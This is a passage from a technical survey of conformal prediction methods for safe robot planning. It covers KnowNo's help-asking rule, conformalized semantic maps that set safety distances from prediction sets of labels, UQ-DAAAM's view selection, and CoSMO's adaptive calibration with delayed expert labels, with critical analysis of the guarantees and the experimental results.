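A robot that asks for help all the time is safe but gets little done. Some of its questions are useful, like the one about the bowls, but many aren't. In one of HERACLEs' simulated runs, the sub-task was to bring a drink to a certain place, and the prediction set contained both going to the water bottle and going to a can of Coke. The symbolic planner had no alternative to offer, so the robot asked a person, although either drink would have been fine. The rule counts the options but ignores what would happen if the robot chose the wrong one, so it treats two acceptable drinks the same way as a plastic bowl and a metal one.

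Smaller sets also don't necessarily mean fewer questions. Conformal prediction gives the smallest sets on average if the model's scores are true probabilities, but the robot asks for help whenever more than one option remains. In KnowNo's kitchen scenarios, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2L reduced the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86. The help rate stayed at 67% because the reduction came mostly from sets of three and four options. Ren and colleagues suggest designing the method to produce as many single-option sets as possible.

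Using a better language model reduces requests for help more directly. At a target of 95%, Wang and colleagues report a help rate of 2.6% for HERACLEs with GPT-3.5, compared with 12% for Llama 2 and 24% for Llama 3. The missions were no more ambiguous for the weaker models, so the extra requests came from gaps in the models' knowledge.

Several later methods therefore try to improve the scores before calibration. Introspective planning (2024) gives the language model a library of worked examples in which people have chosen safe plans. The model retrieves the relevant examples and reasons about whether the instruction is ambiguous before it scores the options. Combined uncertainty estimation (2025) measures the model's ignorance separately from the uncertainty inherent in the task, so the robot can respond to each differently. CoFineLLM (2026) fine-tunes the model with an objective that penalises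 large prediction sets. Engineers using any of these methods still have to calibrate the final model on fresh cases, because the examples that shaped its scores can't be used to estimate how often it errs on new ones.

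## Conformalized semantic maps: safety distances from sets of possible labels

KnowNo's robot asks a person when it is unsure. A robot that drives past dozens of objects can't stop to ask about each one, but it can keep farther away from those it is unsure about. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that does this. Each class of object has its own safety distance, so mistaking one class for another produces an error that can be measured in metres, and the planner can treat it much like an error in a distance sensor.

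### The mission and the map

The robot has to reach a goal in an environment it has never seen. On the way, it must stay at least $d_k$ from every object of class $k$. In the main experiments, this distance was 4 metres for a person, 2 for a truck, 1 for a car and 0.5 for a tree. The robot knows its own position exactly, and the objects do not move.

A camera supplies colour and depth images, and a segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel. An existing mapping algorithm combines these classes with the depth readings in a grid. For each cell $j$ observed by time $t$, the map stores a probability $p_t(m_j = k)$ for each class $k$, including free space. The algorithm updates these values using a model of the sensor's errors. Sundarsingh and colleagues point out that such models are inaccurate in practice, so the values are not true probabilities.

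The segmentation network was a Detectron2 model trained on COCO, a standard dataset of labelled photographs. It is a conventional network with a fixed list of classes, not a foundation model. The planner uses only the probabilities in the map, so a VLM that scores the same classes could replace the network. The guarantee would still hold after recalibration, but path lengths and success rates would have to be measured again, because a different model could produce much larger or smaller prediction sets.

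### From the worst label error to a distance

KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks, and this planner calibrates on whole environments. In each calibration environment $i$, the engineer knows the true class $k_j^*$ of every cell. The nonconformity score is the largest error that the map makes anywhere:

$$s_i = \max_{\text{paths},\; t,\; j}\ \big(1 - p_t(m_j = k_j^*)\big).$$

The maximum is over every cell the robot has detected, every time step and every path it could have taken. If the map gives the true class a probability of at least 0.6 everywhere except at one person behind a tree, where it gives 0.05, the environment's score is 0.95.

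Conformal prediction turns the scores of all calibration environments into one threshold $\hat{s}$. In a new environment, the prediction set of each cell contains every class that is probable enough:

$$C_j = \{k : p_t(m_j = k) \ge 1 - \hat{s}\}.$$

The planner then assumes the class in the set that demands the most room:

$$\|x_{t+1} - c_j\| \ge \max_{k \in C_j} d_k + r_m.$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the robot's next position and $c_j$ is the centre of the cell. The cell width $r_m$ allows for an object that fills the cell to its edges.

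With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the new environment's score is at most $\hat{s}$, and then every prediction set contains the true class at every step. The planner therefore keeps at least the distance from each cell that the cell's true class requires, so the whole route is safe.

Like KnowNo's whole-task score, this method does not require adding up separate errors. The test environments measured 70 by 25 metres, or 1,750 one-metre cells. If errors were added up cell by cell, each cell would need 99.994% coverage to meet a 90% target. That would take more than 17,000 calibration cases even for a single moment in time, whereas Sundarsingh and colleagues used 50 environments.

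The drawback is that a single badly mapped cell in one environment sets the threshold $\hat{s}$ for every object the robot meets. Sundarsingh's group uses KnowNo's stricter calibration formula, at 90% confidence instead of 99%. With 50 environments and a 95% target, the formula makes $\hat{s}$ the largest of the 50 scores.

### A cell that could be a sofa, a bathtub or a person

*CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that may pass close to a sofa but should keep a moderate distance from a slippery bathtub and a large one from a person. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose these distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 metres, and the map gives one cell a probability of 0.62 for sofa, 0.25 for bathtub and 0.13 for person.

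A planner that trusts the most likely label keeps a distance of 0.1 metres. If calibration gives $\hat{s} = 0.8$, the probability threshold is 0.2, so the prediction set contains sofa and bathtub, and the planner keeps 0.5 metres. If $\hat{s} = 0.9$, the threshold is 0.1, so the set also includes person, and the planner keeps 1.0 metre. In each case, the planner adds the cell width to the distance.

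Averaging the three distances by probability would give 0.32 metres, which is too close to a bathtub and much too close to a person. The object is only one of the three things, so only the largest distance is safe whichever it turns out to be. The rule also does not depend on how far a label's probability exceeds the threshold. The robot stays one metre from a cell whether its probability of being a person is 0.13 or 0.99.

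### Exploring when no route is left

Large safety distances can block every route to the goal. At each step, A*, a standard search algorithm, looks for a path that respects all the required distances. If it finds one, the robot moves one step along it, takes new images, updates the map and searches again. If it finds none, the robot explores by moving to a random position near a cell whose prediction set has several labels, still keeping every required distance, and looks again.

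Suppose the cell in the example is next to a doorway, and the robot can keep at most 0.7 metres away from it while passing through (ignoring the cell's width). With a threshold of 0.1, the robot can't go through while "person" is in the set. A view from another side might lower the probability of a person from 0.13 to 0.04, which would remove "person" from the set. The required distance would then fall to 0.5 metres, and the robot could go through.

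The theorem assumes that exploration always ends this way. If the cell does contain a person, better views will only confirm it, and the robot could explore forever. Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest that the robot could then lower its target to the highest success rate for which a route exists. They say that the mission would succeed at this lower rate, but that doesn't follow. The robot would pick the target after seeing the environment, and the environments that force a low target may be those where the map is least reliable.

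### Why the score covers every path

A robot's mapping errors depend on its viewpoints, which depend on its planner. If an engineer drove the robot through the calibration environments and computed a threshold from the recorded errors, the robot would behave differently once its planner used that threshold. It would keep different distances, take different routes and see objects from angles that the calibration never covered. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence*, and Sundarsingh's group adopted their solution.

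Dixit's robot avoids obstacles without regard to their class. A pre-trained detector draws boxes around them, and calibration enlarges the boxes. In environment $i$, let $A_i$ be the space that the obstacles really occupy and $B_{s,i}$ the boxes that the detector predicts from position $s$. The score is the smallest enlargement that would have been enough from every position:

$$U_i = \min\{q : A_i \subseteq B_{s,i} + \Delta_q \ \text{ for all } s\},$$

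where $\Delta_q$ moves each face of a box outwards by $q$. The score describes the environment and the detector, and the robot's route no longer enters into it. Only the environments have to be exchangeable.

For comparison, Dixit and colleagues also calibrated on errors averaged over positions. At a target of 85%, this enlarged the boxes by 0.02 metres, compared with 0.73 metres when they calibrated on the worst-case error. They tested both on a four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of real chairs. The robot stayed safe in 90% of trials with the worst-case boxes, but with the averaged ones it mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

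Taking the maximum over paths also lets a robot explore without invalidating the guarantee. The multi-robot planner S-ATLAS reshuffles its robots until their prediction sets look certain, which can favour confident mistakes. A robot that keeps looking until "person" drops out of a prediction set runs the same risk, since it may stop at the one angle from which a person resembles a sofa. If the calibration score includes the worst angle in each environment, the guarantee holds at all angles at once, so the robot can stop at any time.

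### Ten paths instead of all of them

The maximum is over infinitely many paths, so Sundarsingh and colleagues approximate it with ten paths per calibration environment, each between a randomly chosen start and goal. The largest error on ten paths can't exceed the largest error on all of them, so the approximation can only err on the unsafe side. If it does, $\hat{s}$ is too small and the probability threshold too high, and the sets may omit the true class more often than the target allows.

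The guarantee for every possible path is therefore lost. A weaker guarantee would hold if the robot's test route were drawn at random from the same distribution as the ten sample paths, but the planner chooses its route in response to the prediction sets. Exploration is the least protected, because the sample paths are ordinary trips from start to goal, with no moves made to shrink a prediction set. Dixit and colleagues also calibrated on a finite sample, but theirs was a fixed set of positions that a planner can use as waypoints, so a planner that keeps to them never relies on a view from an uncalibrated position. Calibrating on ten sample paths does not restrict the robot's route in this way.

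The number of calibration paths per environment made little visible difference to coverage. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated with 1, 5, 10 and 20 paths at a 90% target, and every prediction set contained the true class in 90%, 88%, 90% and 90% of the test environments, respectively. With only 61 test environments, chance moves these rates by about four percentage points. More paths did make the robot more cautious. Going from 1 to 20 paths lengthened the average route from 64 to 77 metres and raised the share spent on exploration from 6% to 19%. The test missions also ran between random starts and goals, so they only mildly tested routes unlike the calibration paths.

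### Success rates against the targets

The simulated robot was a wheeled vehicle with a forward-facing camera that had a 90-degree field of view. Each environment contained a car, a truck, a person and nine trees in fixed rows, with the person usually placed near the trees and often partly hidden by them. Two other planners were used for comparison. The uncertainty-agnostic planner assumes that each cell's most likely class is correct. The uncertainty-informed planner treats the map's numbers as true probabilities and adds classes, most likely first, until their total reaches the target, as Simple Set does in the KnowNo experiments.

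| Planner | Target | All true classes in their sets | Mission completed safely | Path length | Share exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 95% | 93% | 98% | 74.7 m | 19% |
| Conformal | 90% | 90% | 97% | 71.7 m | 19% |
| Conformal | 85% | 87% | 95% | 69.7 m | 11% |
| Uncertainty-informed | 95% | 58% | 93% | 69.7 m | 8% |
| Uncertainty-informed | 90% | 42% | 77% | 66.1 m | 5% |
| Uncertainty-informed | 85% | 35% | 75% | 62.5 m | 5% |
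| Uncertainty-agnostic | none | 10% | 66% | 48.9 m | none |

The conformal planner's coverage stayed close to each target, and the small shortfall at 95% is within chance variation. Its missions succeeded more often than its label sets were correct because harmless errors also count against coverage. A wrong label on a distant tree makes the whole environment a mapping failure, even if the robot never goes near that tree.

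Most of the other planners' failures involved the partly hidden person. In one case, the most likely class for the person's cell was "tree". The uncertainty-informed planner's set contained only "tree", because the map's confidence in that label alone was high enough to reach the target. The conformal set contained "tree", "person" and "free space", so the robot kept the 4-metre safety distance for a person.

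The conformal planner's safety advantage is smaller when the two planners are equally cautious than when they have the same target. The uncertainty-informed planner set to 95% and the conformal planner set to 85% travelled equally far, and their success rates of 93% and 95% are statistically indistinguishable. Calibration adds a setting that operators can trust. An operator who set the uncertainty-informed planner to 90% got a success rate of 77%, and could not have known this in advance.

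This caution made the conformal planner's routes 43–53% longer than those of the planner that ignores uncertainty. The comparison does not include a planner that keeps 4 metres from everything, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from telling objects apart rather than from general caution.

Sundarsingh and colleagues also changed the environments without recalibrating, placing one to ten trees at random and simulating dusk and dawn instead of midday. At a 90% target, coverage fell from 90% to 80%, and mission success fell from 97% to 93%. The new tree positions mattered more than the light. Mission success stayed above the target only because not every mapping error led to an actual violation, which the theorem does not guarantee.

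A real wheeled robot then drove among people, cars, motorcycles and trees using the thresholds from simulation. Its route grew from 24.4 metres at the 90% setting to 25.8 metres at 99%. The robot behaved as intended, but the test does not demonstrate the guarantee, because the calibration environments contained no motorcycles and 50 environments are too few for a 99% target.

### Objects that return no measurement

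The guarantee covers wrong labels but not missing ones. If no reading falls on a cell within the sensor's range, the planner treats the cell as free space. Sundarsingh and colleagues assume that the sensor is omnidirectional, always returns a reading from any occupied cell within range, and has a range at least as long as the largest safety distance.

The glass table from the earlier example violates this assumption if the depth camera sees through it. The map never updates the table's cells, so they have no prediction set and no safety distance. The calibration score also excludes them, because it takes the maximum over detected cells only. Calibrating in rooms with glass tables could therefore give the same threshold as calibrating in rooms without them.

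The guarantee covers a different kind of miss, where the depth camera gets a reading from a person but the network labels those pixels as free space. This error in the map counts like any other, which is why the prediction set in the partly hidden person's cell included "free space".

Occlusion can also break the assumption, even when the sensor works correctly. A person completely hidden behind a tree returns no reading, so their cell counts as free. If the required distance is 4 metres, the robot may already be too close when the person comes into view. The simulated robot's narrow field of view broke the assumption too, but this caused no mission failures in the tests. Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest that the robot could turn on the spot to check its blind areas.

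Dixit and colleagues handle these cases more cautiously. Their map has a third category, unknown space, which the robot may not assume to be free. Their score also penalises missed obstacles, because the enlarged boxes must contain every obstacle and a missed chair can only be covered by enlarging another object's box. This works because every obstacle in their problem has the same distance requirement.

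A prediction set also cannot contain the correct label for an object whose class is missing from the list, such as a wheelchair when the list has no "wheelchair" entry. Wang and colleagues start from this problem in *CoSMO*, which adds classes and recalibrates while the robot operates.

### UQ-DAAAM: choosing views that make descriptions agree

Sundarsingh's planner picks its exploration viewpoints at random. In *Remember with Confidence*, Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026) developed a more selective way to decide which objects need another look and which views to use. Their system, UQ-DAAAM, extends DAAAM, which builds a three-dimensional map of objects over time and gives each object a written description from a VLM. DAAAM stores these descriptions as fact, so a blurred or distant view can leave a wrong description in the robot's memory.

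UQ-DAAAM has the VLM describe each object from three views and measures how much the descriptions differ. A text encoder turns description $i$ into a vector $r_i$ of length one, so that similar meanings point in similar directions. A weight $\gamma_i$ makes the vector longer if the VLM gave its own words a low average probability. With the weighted vectors $\gamma_i r_i$ as the columns of a matrix $Z$, the uncertainty score is

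$$u = \log\det\big(Z^\top Z + \lambda I\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two descriptions with weights of one, it is about $1 - c^2$, where $c$ is their similarity. Two near-identical descriptions with $c = 0.95$ give 0.10, and two that have little in common, with $c = 0.3$, give 0.91.

For each object with a score above a threshold, the system selects up to two more views from frames the camera has already recorded, preferring those in which the object is large and central. The robot does not move to get these views. In the experiments, the system generated the extra descriptions as the mapping program shut down. A language model then merges all the descriptions of an object into one.

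The effect of a new view on the score has a simple form:

$$u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}} = \log\big(\gamma^2 + \lambda - \eta\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the new description's weight, and $\eta$ measures how much of that description the earlier ones already contain. The score falls if the bracket is below one. Zhang and colleagues prove that a higher-quality view is at least as likely to lower the score as a lower-quality one. Their proof assumes that better views tend to produce smaller values of the bracket, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem does not bound how often a description is correct, so it is a much weaker kind of guarantee than coverage.

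The score also has a weakness. If the VLM is fully confident ($\gamma = 1$), the bracket in the formula can't noticeably exceed one, so a new description that contradicts all the earlier ones leaves the score unchanged, and any overlap lowers it. A drop in the score is therefore only partial evidence that the views agree.

With two extra views per object, UQ-DAAAM brought 92.3% of the uncertain objects below the threshold, compared with 34.2% when the system chose objects by the quality of their existing views and 5.6% when it chose them at random. This comparison favours UQ-DAAAM because it spends its extra views on the objects that the measure counts. In a more informative test, another language model used the stored descriptions to answer questions about drives of up to 1.64 kilometres. Its accuracy was 71% with DAAAM, 74% when the extra views went to poorly seen objects, and 76% with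 UQ-DAAAM. Compared with DAAAM, UQ-DAAAM reduced the average error on location questions from 41.8 to 37.8 metres, but increased it from 53.5 to 58.9 metres on the longest sequences.

Descriptions can also agree and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues show a bicycle rack whose first descriptions included a mailbox and a rubbish bin. Given a clearer view, the VLM described a phone booth with a sliding glass door. The score fell from 0.891 to 0.822, and the robot stored the phone booth in its memory. If a VLM makes the same mistake from every angle, the score will be low from the start and the system won't look again. A conformal threshold would at least reflect such mistakes, provided they also occurred in the calibration environments.

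UQ-DAAAM sets no constraint on a planner, and its merged descriptions would be a risky source of safety distances. When early and later views conflict, the language model is instructed to keep only the later version. One distant object first appeared as a person with a lanyard, then as a landscape painting and a mannequin. Closer views showed an animal sculpture, and the final description reads "a giraffe or a horse". Dropping the person was right in this case, but if the later view had been wrong, a planner that relied on the merged description would have let the robot come as close to a real person as to a sculpture.

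## CoSMO: calibration during operation with new object categories

CoSMO, the 2026 system by Wang and colleagues, updates the list of classes and the threshold while the robot drives, whereas Sundarsingh and colleagues fix both before their robot sets off.

### Why a new label breaks an old threshold

Classifiers usually turn raw scores into probabilities with softmax, which divides each label's exponentiated score by the sum over all labels. Adding a label raises this sum, so every existing probability falls. Suppose a cell has a probability of 0.60 for "sofa" and 0.40 for "bathtub", and the prediction set includes every label above 0.35 (invented figures). If an engineer adds "armchair" and it scores as high as "sofa", the probabilities become 0.375 for "sofa", 0.25 for "bathtub" and 0.375 for "armchair". "Bathtub" drops out of the set and the robot may drive closer to the cell, although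 the image has not changed.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect by keeping the softmax threshold fixed while the list grew from one label to four. Coverage fell from 100% to zero. The 100% means little, because a single label always has a probability of one, but the fall shows that an engineer would have to recalibrate after adding each label.

The data also change as the robot moves, so a threshold calibrated in bedrooms may be wrong in kitchens. Dixit and colleagues' worst-case score allows for changes in the robot's route, but not for a new kind of environment.

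### Distances between images and words

CoSMO avoids softmax by using the VLM's internal vectors. Models of the CLIP type contain an image encoder and a text encoder. Training aligns them so that a picture and a phrase that describes it produce vectors, called embeddings, that point in similar directions. CoSMO stores an image vector $v_j$ for each cell $j$ of its map. The nonconformity score $s$ of a label $l$ is the distance between $v_j$ and the label's text vector $\psi(l)$, for example one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The prediction set is

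$$C_j = \{\,l \in \mathcal{V}_t : s(v_j, \psi(l)) \le Q_t\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{V}_t$ is the dictionary of labels known at time $t$ and $Q_t$ is the current threshold. The planner then keeps the largest safety distance in the set, as Sundarsingh's does.

Suppose the threshold is 0.26 and a cell's distances are 0.22 to "sofa", 0.25 to "bathtub" and 0.29 to "person". The set is {sofa, bathtub}. If "armchair" is added to the dictionary at a distance of 0.21, it joins the set and the other distances don't change. The robot doesn't need to rebuild its map, because it can compare the new text vector with the image vectors it has already stored.

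The drawback of this independence is that a single absolute threshold ignores how the labels rank against each other, while CLIP classifies by an image's relative scores across all the labels, as *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) points out. Image and text vectors also cluster in separate regions of the space, according to *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026), so even a correct label lies some distance from the image. Calibration corrects for the scale of these distances but can't restore the comparison between labels. A hazard whose text vector lies near many images will therefore enter many sets and keep the robot away from harmless furniture.

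### Labels that arrive late

The robot needs true labels to calibrate during operation. CoSMO gets them from an "expert", which can be a larger model in the cloud or a person. At every step the robot queries the expert about the cells around it, and $\tau$ steps later the expert returns their labels and safety distances. In most of the simulations, the expert was the dataset's annotation, which is correct by definition.

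CoSMO adds each new label and its distance to the dictionary, which starts empty. Entries are permanent, so if the expert sets a distance too small, it stays too small. CoSMO also compares the labels with the image vectors from the time of the question to check whether the threshold was high enough.

CoSMO does not write the expert's labels into the map. This choice is puzzling for furniture, because a label would still be correct when it arrived. A robot that stored the labels would need prediction sets only for cells that the expert had not yet labelled, but the experiments don't include such a robot.

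### The adaptive update

The rule that moves the threshold is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data that change over time in unknown ways. It leaves the target miss rate $\alpha$ alone and adjusts a working rate $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t), \qquad Q_{t+1} = \hat{Q}(1-\alpha_{t+1}).$$

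Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\hat{Q}(p)$ is the value that a fraction $p$ of past scores do not exceed. CoSMO uses $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$.

Suppose $\alpha_t$ is 0.1, so the threshold is the 90th percentile of past scores, say 0.26. The expert labels three nearby cells, and the distances from the image vectors to the true labels are 0.19, 0.22 and 0.24. All are below 0.26, so $\text{err}_t = 0$ and $\alpha_{t+1} = 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.105$. The threshold drops to the 89.5th percentile, and the sets shrink slightly.

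Now suppose one of the cells held a half-hidden person at a distance of 0.31. Then $\text{err}_t = 1$ and $\alpha_{t+1} = 0.1 + 0.05 \times (0.1 - 1) = 0.055$. The threshold rises to the 94.5th percentile, perhaps 0.28, which is still below that person's 0.31. A second miss lowers $\alpha_t$ to 0.01. A third lowers it below zero, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set includes every known label.

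A miss lowers the working rate $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and a covered step raises it by 0.005, so it stays level only when one step in ten is a miss. A robot with no misses keeps lowering its threshold until some occur. The rule makes 10% a target for the miss rate, whereas a safety engineer would want it to be a maximum.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on stock-market volatility. A fixed threshold failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive threshold kept coverage near 90% over two-year windows. Their step size was 0.005, a tenth of CoSMO's. A larger step lets the threshold adapt faster to a new room, but makes the sets swing between too large and too small.

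### One score for the whole neighbourhood

CoSMO records at most one miss per step, however many cells are wrong. Its score is the worst distance to a true label $l_j$ among the cells in the robot's neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}$:

$$S_t = \max_{j \in \mathcal{N}}\ s\big(v_j, \psi(l_j)\big).$$

$S_t$ is at most $Q_t$ exactly when every true label in the neighbourhood is close enough, so the allowed miss rate of 10% applies to the whole neighbourhood. In the experiments, the neighbourhood had a radius of 0.6 metres and contained about 113 cells, each 10 centimetres wide. Dividing the 10% among them would allow each cell a miss rate of only 0.09%. Sundarsingh's planner also avoids this division, by taking the maximum over an entire environment. CoSMO takes the maximum over only the current neighbourhood at each time step, so a badly mapped cell raises the scores only of steps the robot spends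 near it.

The radius must be at least the largest safety distance plus the distance the robot can travel in one step. With a largest safety distance of 0.5 metres, the robot can move at most 10 centimetres per step. The safety theorem also assumes that the camera sees the whole neighbourhood at every step and that obstacle detection is reliable, so the glass table is still unprotected.

### The long-run bound and the cost of delay

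For any sequence of data, Gibbs and Candès prove that after $T$ steps

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

The proof relies on $\alpha_t$ staying within a limited range. When $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite, so a miss is impossible and the update raises $\alpha_t$. When it rises above one, the threshold excludes everything, so the update lowers it. The total change in $\alpha_t$ is $\gamma$ times the sum of the differences $\alpha - \text{err}_t$. Since that change is limited, the average difference must shrink towards zero. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies the same update to learned world models, states the bound on condition that $\alpha_t$ is not clipped. Keeping $\alpha_t$ above 0.01 to prevent infinite thresholds would therefore lose the guarantee.

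With CoSMO's settings, the right side is $19/T$. After 1,000 steps the miss rate is within 1.9 percentage points of the 10% target, but after 100 steps it could be as high as 29%. Because the bound makes no assumption about the data, it holds even if the scores are useless. A robot that ignored its camera and admitted every label in nine out of ten steps and no labels in the tenth would also have a miss rate of 10%.

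The bound is unaffected by delay, but only because of what CoSMO counts as a miss. It compares a score from $\tau$ steps ago with the current threshold, so $\text{err}_t$ describes a prediction set that the robot never used. To reach the sets that did steer the robot, Wang and colleagues assume that the distribution of scores changes by at most $\Delta$ per step, and that the dependence between successive neighbourhoods shifts probabilities by at most $\epsilon$. If the planner always keeps the distances it is given, the long-run average probability of a violation is then at most

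$$\alpha + \tau\Delta + 2\epsilon.$$

With a delay of 20 steps and a $\Delta$ of half a percentage point, the delay alone adds 10 percentage points to the permitted rate, doubling it. A realistic $\Delta$ may be larger, because it has to cover the step when the robot moves from a bedroom into a kitchen.

In a test on 330 simulated episodes with delays of 0 to 100 steps, every threshold settled near 0.257. Coverage fluctuated more with longer delays, but the collision rate stayed between 10.0% and 10.9%, a difference of three episodes. Any practical harm from delay in these homes was therefore too small to detect.

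The term $\tau\Delta$ does not shrink as the robot runs longer, but a different comparison would remove it. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) judge each prediction by the set actually issued. The update then splits into $\tau$ interleaved sequences, each behaving as if there were no delay. With CoSMO's settings and a 20-step delay, their bound is $380/T$, or 3.8 percentage points after 10,000 steps and 0.38 after 100,000.

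*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) also shows that the effect of delay vanishes with time, using one shared threshold. It then covers systems that can keep only a few questions pending and lose the answers to the rest. When only one question can be pending, the error shrinks roughly as the square root of the ratio of the longest delay to $T$, instead of as the ratio itself.

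### Semantic clearance against task success

The main experiment used 2,195 episodes in Matterport3D, a collection of scanned buildings. The robot had to find a series of objects in a home it had never seen, and an episode ended as soon as the robot came too close to a hazard. The required distances, or semantic margins, were 0.5 metres for a table, 0.4 for a cabinet or chest of drawers, 0.3 for a shower and 0.2 for a television. The other 16 categories had no semantic margin, and none of the categories covered people or animals.

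| Condition | Found all objects | Semantic collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 11.3% | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| Most likely label | 18.4% | 13.1% | 68.5% |
| Largest distance for every obstacle | 8.7% | 8.9% | 82.4% |
| CoSMO, dictionary starts empty | 13.8% | 9.8% | 76.4% |
| CoSMO, dictionary known in advance | 10.4% | 9.4% | 80.2% |
| CoSMO, imperfect expert | 16.5% | 10.5% | 73.0% |

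Wang and colleagues report that CoSMO had 61.6% fewer semantic collisions than the geometry-only robot. A robot that trusts the most likely label achieves about four-fifths of that reduction. The geometry-only robot also used a different obstacle detector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the labels.

Calibration accounts for the drop from 13.1% to 9.8%, which is too large to be due to chance. It prevented about 72 collisions but also reduced the number of successful episodes by about 101. Preventing the collisions would justify that loss if the obstacle were a person, but perhaps not if it were a chest of drawers.

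Uniform dilation, which keeps the largest distance from every obstacle, produced slightly fewer collisions than CoSMO, though the difference is within chance variation. CoSMO had the higher success rate, 13.8% against 8.7%. Part of this advantage comes from starting with an empty dictionary. Until the robot has discovered tables, it keeps no semantic margin from them and can pass through gaps that it would later consider closed. With the dictionary loaded from the start, CoSMO's success rate was only 1.7 percentage points above uniform dilation's.

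The margins hinder the robot so much because homes have narrow corridors and doorways. In one of the more open scenes, CoSMO reduced collisions from 12.5% to 7.5% compared with the most-likely-label robot, and success barely changed (14.5% to 14.0%). In a more cramped scene, collisions fell from 26.0% to 23.0% and success from 24.5% to 20.0%. Each scene had only 200 episodes, so these figures are rough. In the 330-episode test, adding 10 centimetres to every safety distance raised the share of episodes in which the robot got stuck from 44% to 47%.

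### Covered labels and collisions on a real robot

A four-legged Unitree Go2 robot then made 30 trips through two indoor scenes looking for a chair. The objects to avoid included a teddy bear, a cat, a dog and figures of Batman and Iron Man. A CLIP-based model ran on the robot, and Grounding-DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, served as the expert with a delay of 0.13 to 0.45 seconds.

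The most likely label was right 58.06% of the time, while CoSMO's sets contained the true label 90.73% of the time. Yet the robot completed only 14 of the 30 trips (46.67%) and had semantic collisions in five (16.67%). With so few trips, the true collision rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%. The trials included no other planner, so they can't show whether CoSMO reduced collisions.

A robot can have high coverage and still collide often, because coverage is an average over many observations and a single uncovered hazard can end a trip. If 100 steps each have 90% coverage, about ten of them will contain a miss, though most misses do no harm, as in Sundarsingh's tests. Collisions can also happen when every label is covered. If the threshold rises while the robot is beside a table, the required distance from the table can become larger than the robot's current distance. The theorem excludes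 this case by assuming that the robot always keeps the distances currently required.

The simulations show only a loose connection between coverage and collisions. On the 330 episodes, CoSMO's collision rate was 9.1% at a coverage target of 20%, 9.4% at 40%, 10.0% at 60%, 8.2% at 80% and 10.3% at 90%. The 20% setting should have had by far the highest rate if coverage controlled collisions. The real robot's 90.73% coverage is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the update steers coverage of the expert's labels towards 90% on any data.

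A long-run average can also hide a dangerous stretch. A robot could cover every label during 900 steps in the living room, miss something on each of 100 steps in the kitchen, and still have 90% coverage. El Halabi and Brandt therefore also report the worst error over any window of 100 or 250 steps. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) goes further and bounds short-term errors in the working rate without requiring knowledge of how fast the data change.

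### Objects that are not yet in the dictionary

CoSMO's guarantee begins only once every relevant label nearby is in the dictionary. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that coverage in ordinary conformal prediction can fall below the target by as much as the probability of meeting a new label. If the target is 90% and one object in five is of a new kind, coverage lies between 70% and 80%. CoSMO's own count leaves out this loss because the algorithm adds the new label first and then checks only whether its distance is below the threshold. It can therefore record a label as covered when the robot's set could not have contained it.

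When no known label is close enough, the set is empty and CoSMO applies no semantic margin, so the robot avoids only the object's physical outline. This happens when the robot has the least reason to trust its perception. If a statistical test indicates that the label could be new, Xie and colleagues instead add a "joker" to the set, which stands for everything unseen. A planner could give the joker the largest safety distance, but the test assumes exchangeable data.

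Wang and colleagues tried margins of 0, 20 and 50 centimetres for empty sets on the 330 episodes. With no delay, the collision rates were 10.3%, 12.1% and 10.9%. With a delay of 50 steps, they were 9.4%, 9.4% and 11.8%. Neither larger margin lowered the collision rate, and at most 6.45% of the collisions involved a category the robot had not yet discovered.

The test was easy, though, because the expert labelled everything within 0.6 metres and no hazard needed more than 0.5 metres of clearance. When there was no delay, the dictionary therefore contained each hazard before the robot could get too close. This protection would not hold if a real expert overlooked an object.

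The paper also proves that the guarantee extends to empty sets if they receive the largest safety distance of any category, including those still undiscovered. In the test, this distance was 50 centimetres and did not visibly reduce success, so zero is a poor default for empty sets outside an experiment. The larger distance would not help with a kettle that resembles a vase if "vase" is in the dictionary and "kettle" isn't, because the set would be {vase} rather than empty, and the robot would keep only the safety distance for a vase from a kettle of boiling water.

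### When the expert is wrong

Replacing the perfect expert with Grounding-DINO changed little in the main experiment. Collisions rose from 9.8% to 10.5%, a difference that chance could explain, and success rose from 13.8% to 16.5%. On the 330 episodes, at a coverage target of 80%, collisions rose from 8.2% to 13.0%. Wang and colleagues write that this version still outperforms the most-likely-label robot, but that robot had a lower collision rate, 12.4%. They plausibly attribute the larger increase to the small sample. Still, this result gives no evidence that calibrating against a realistic expert is better than not calibrating.

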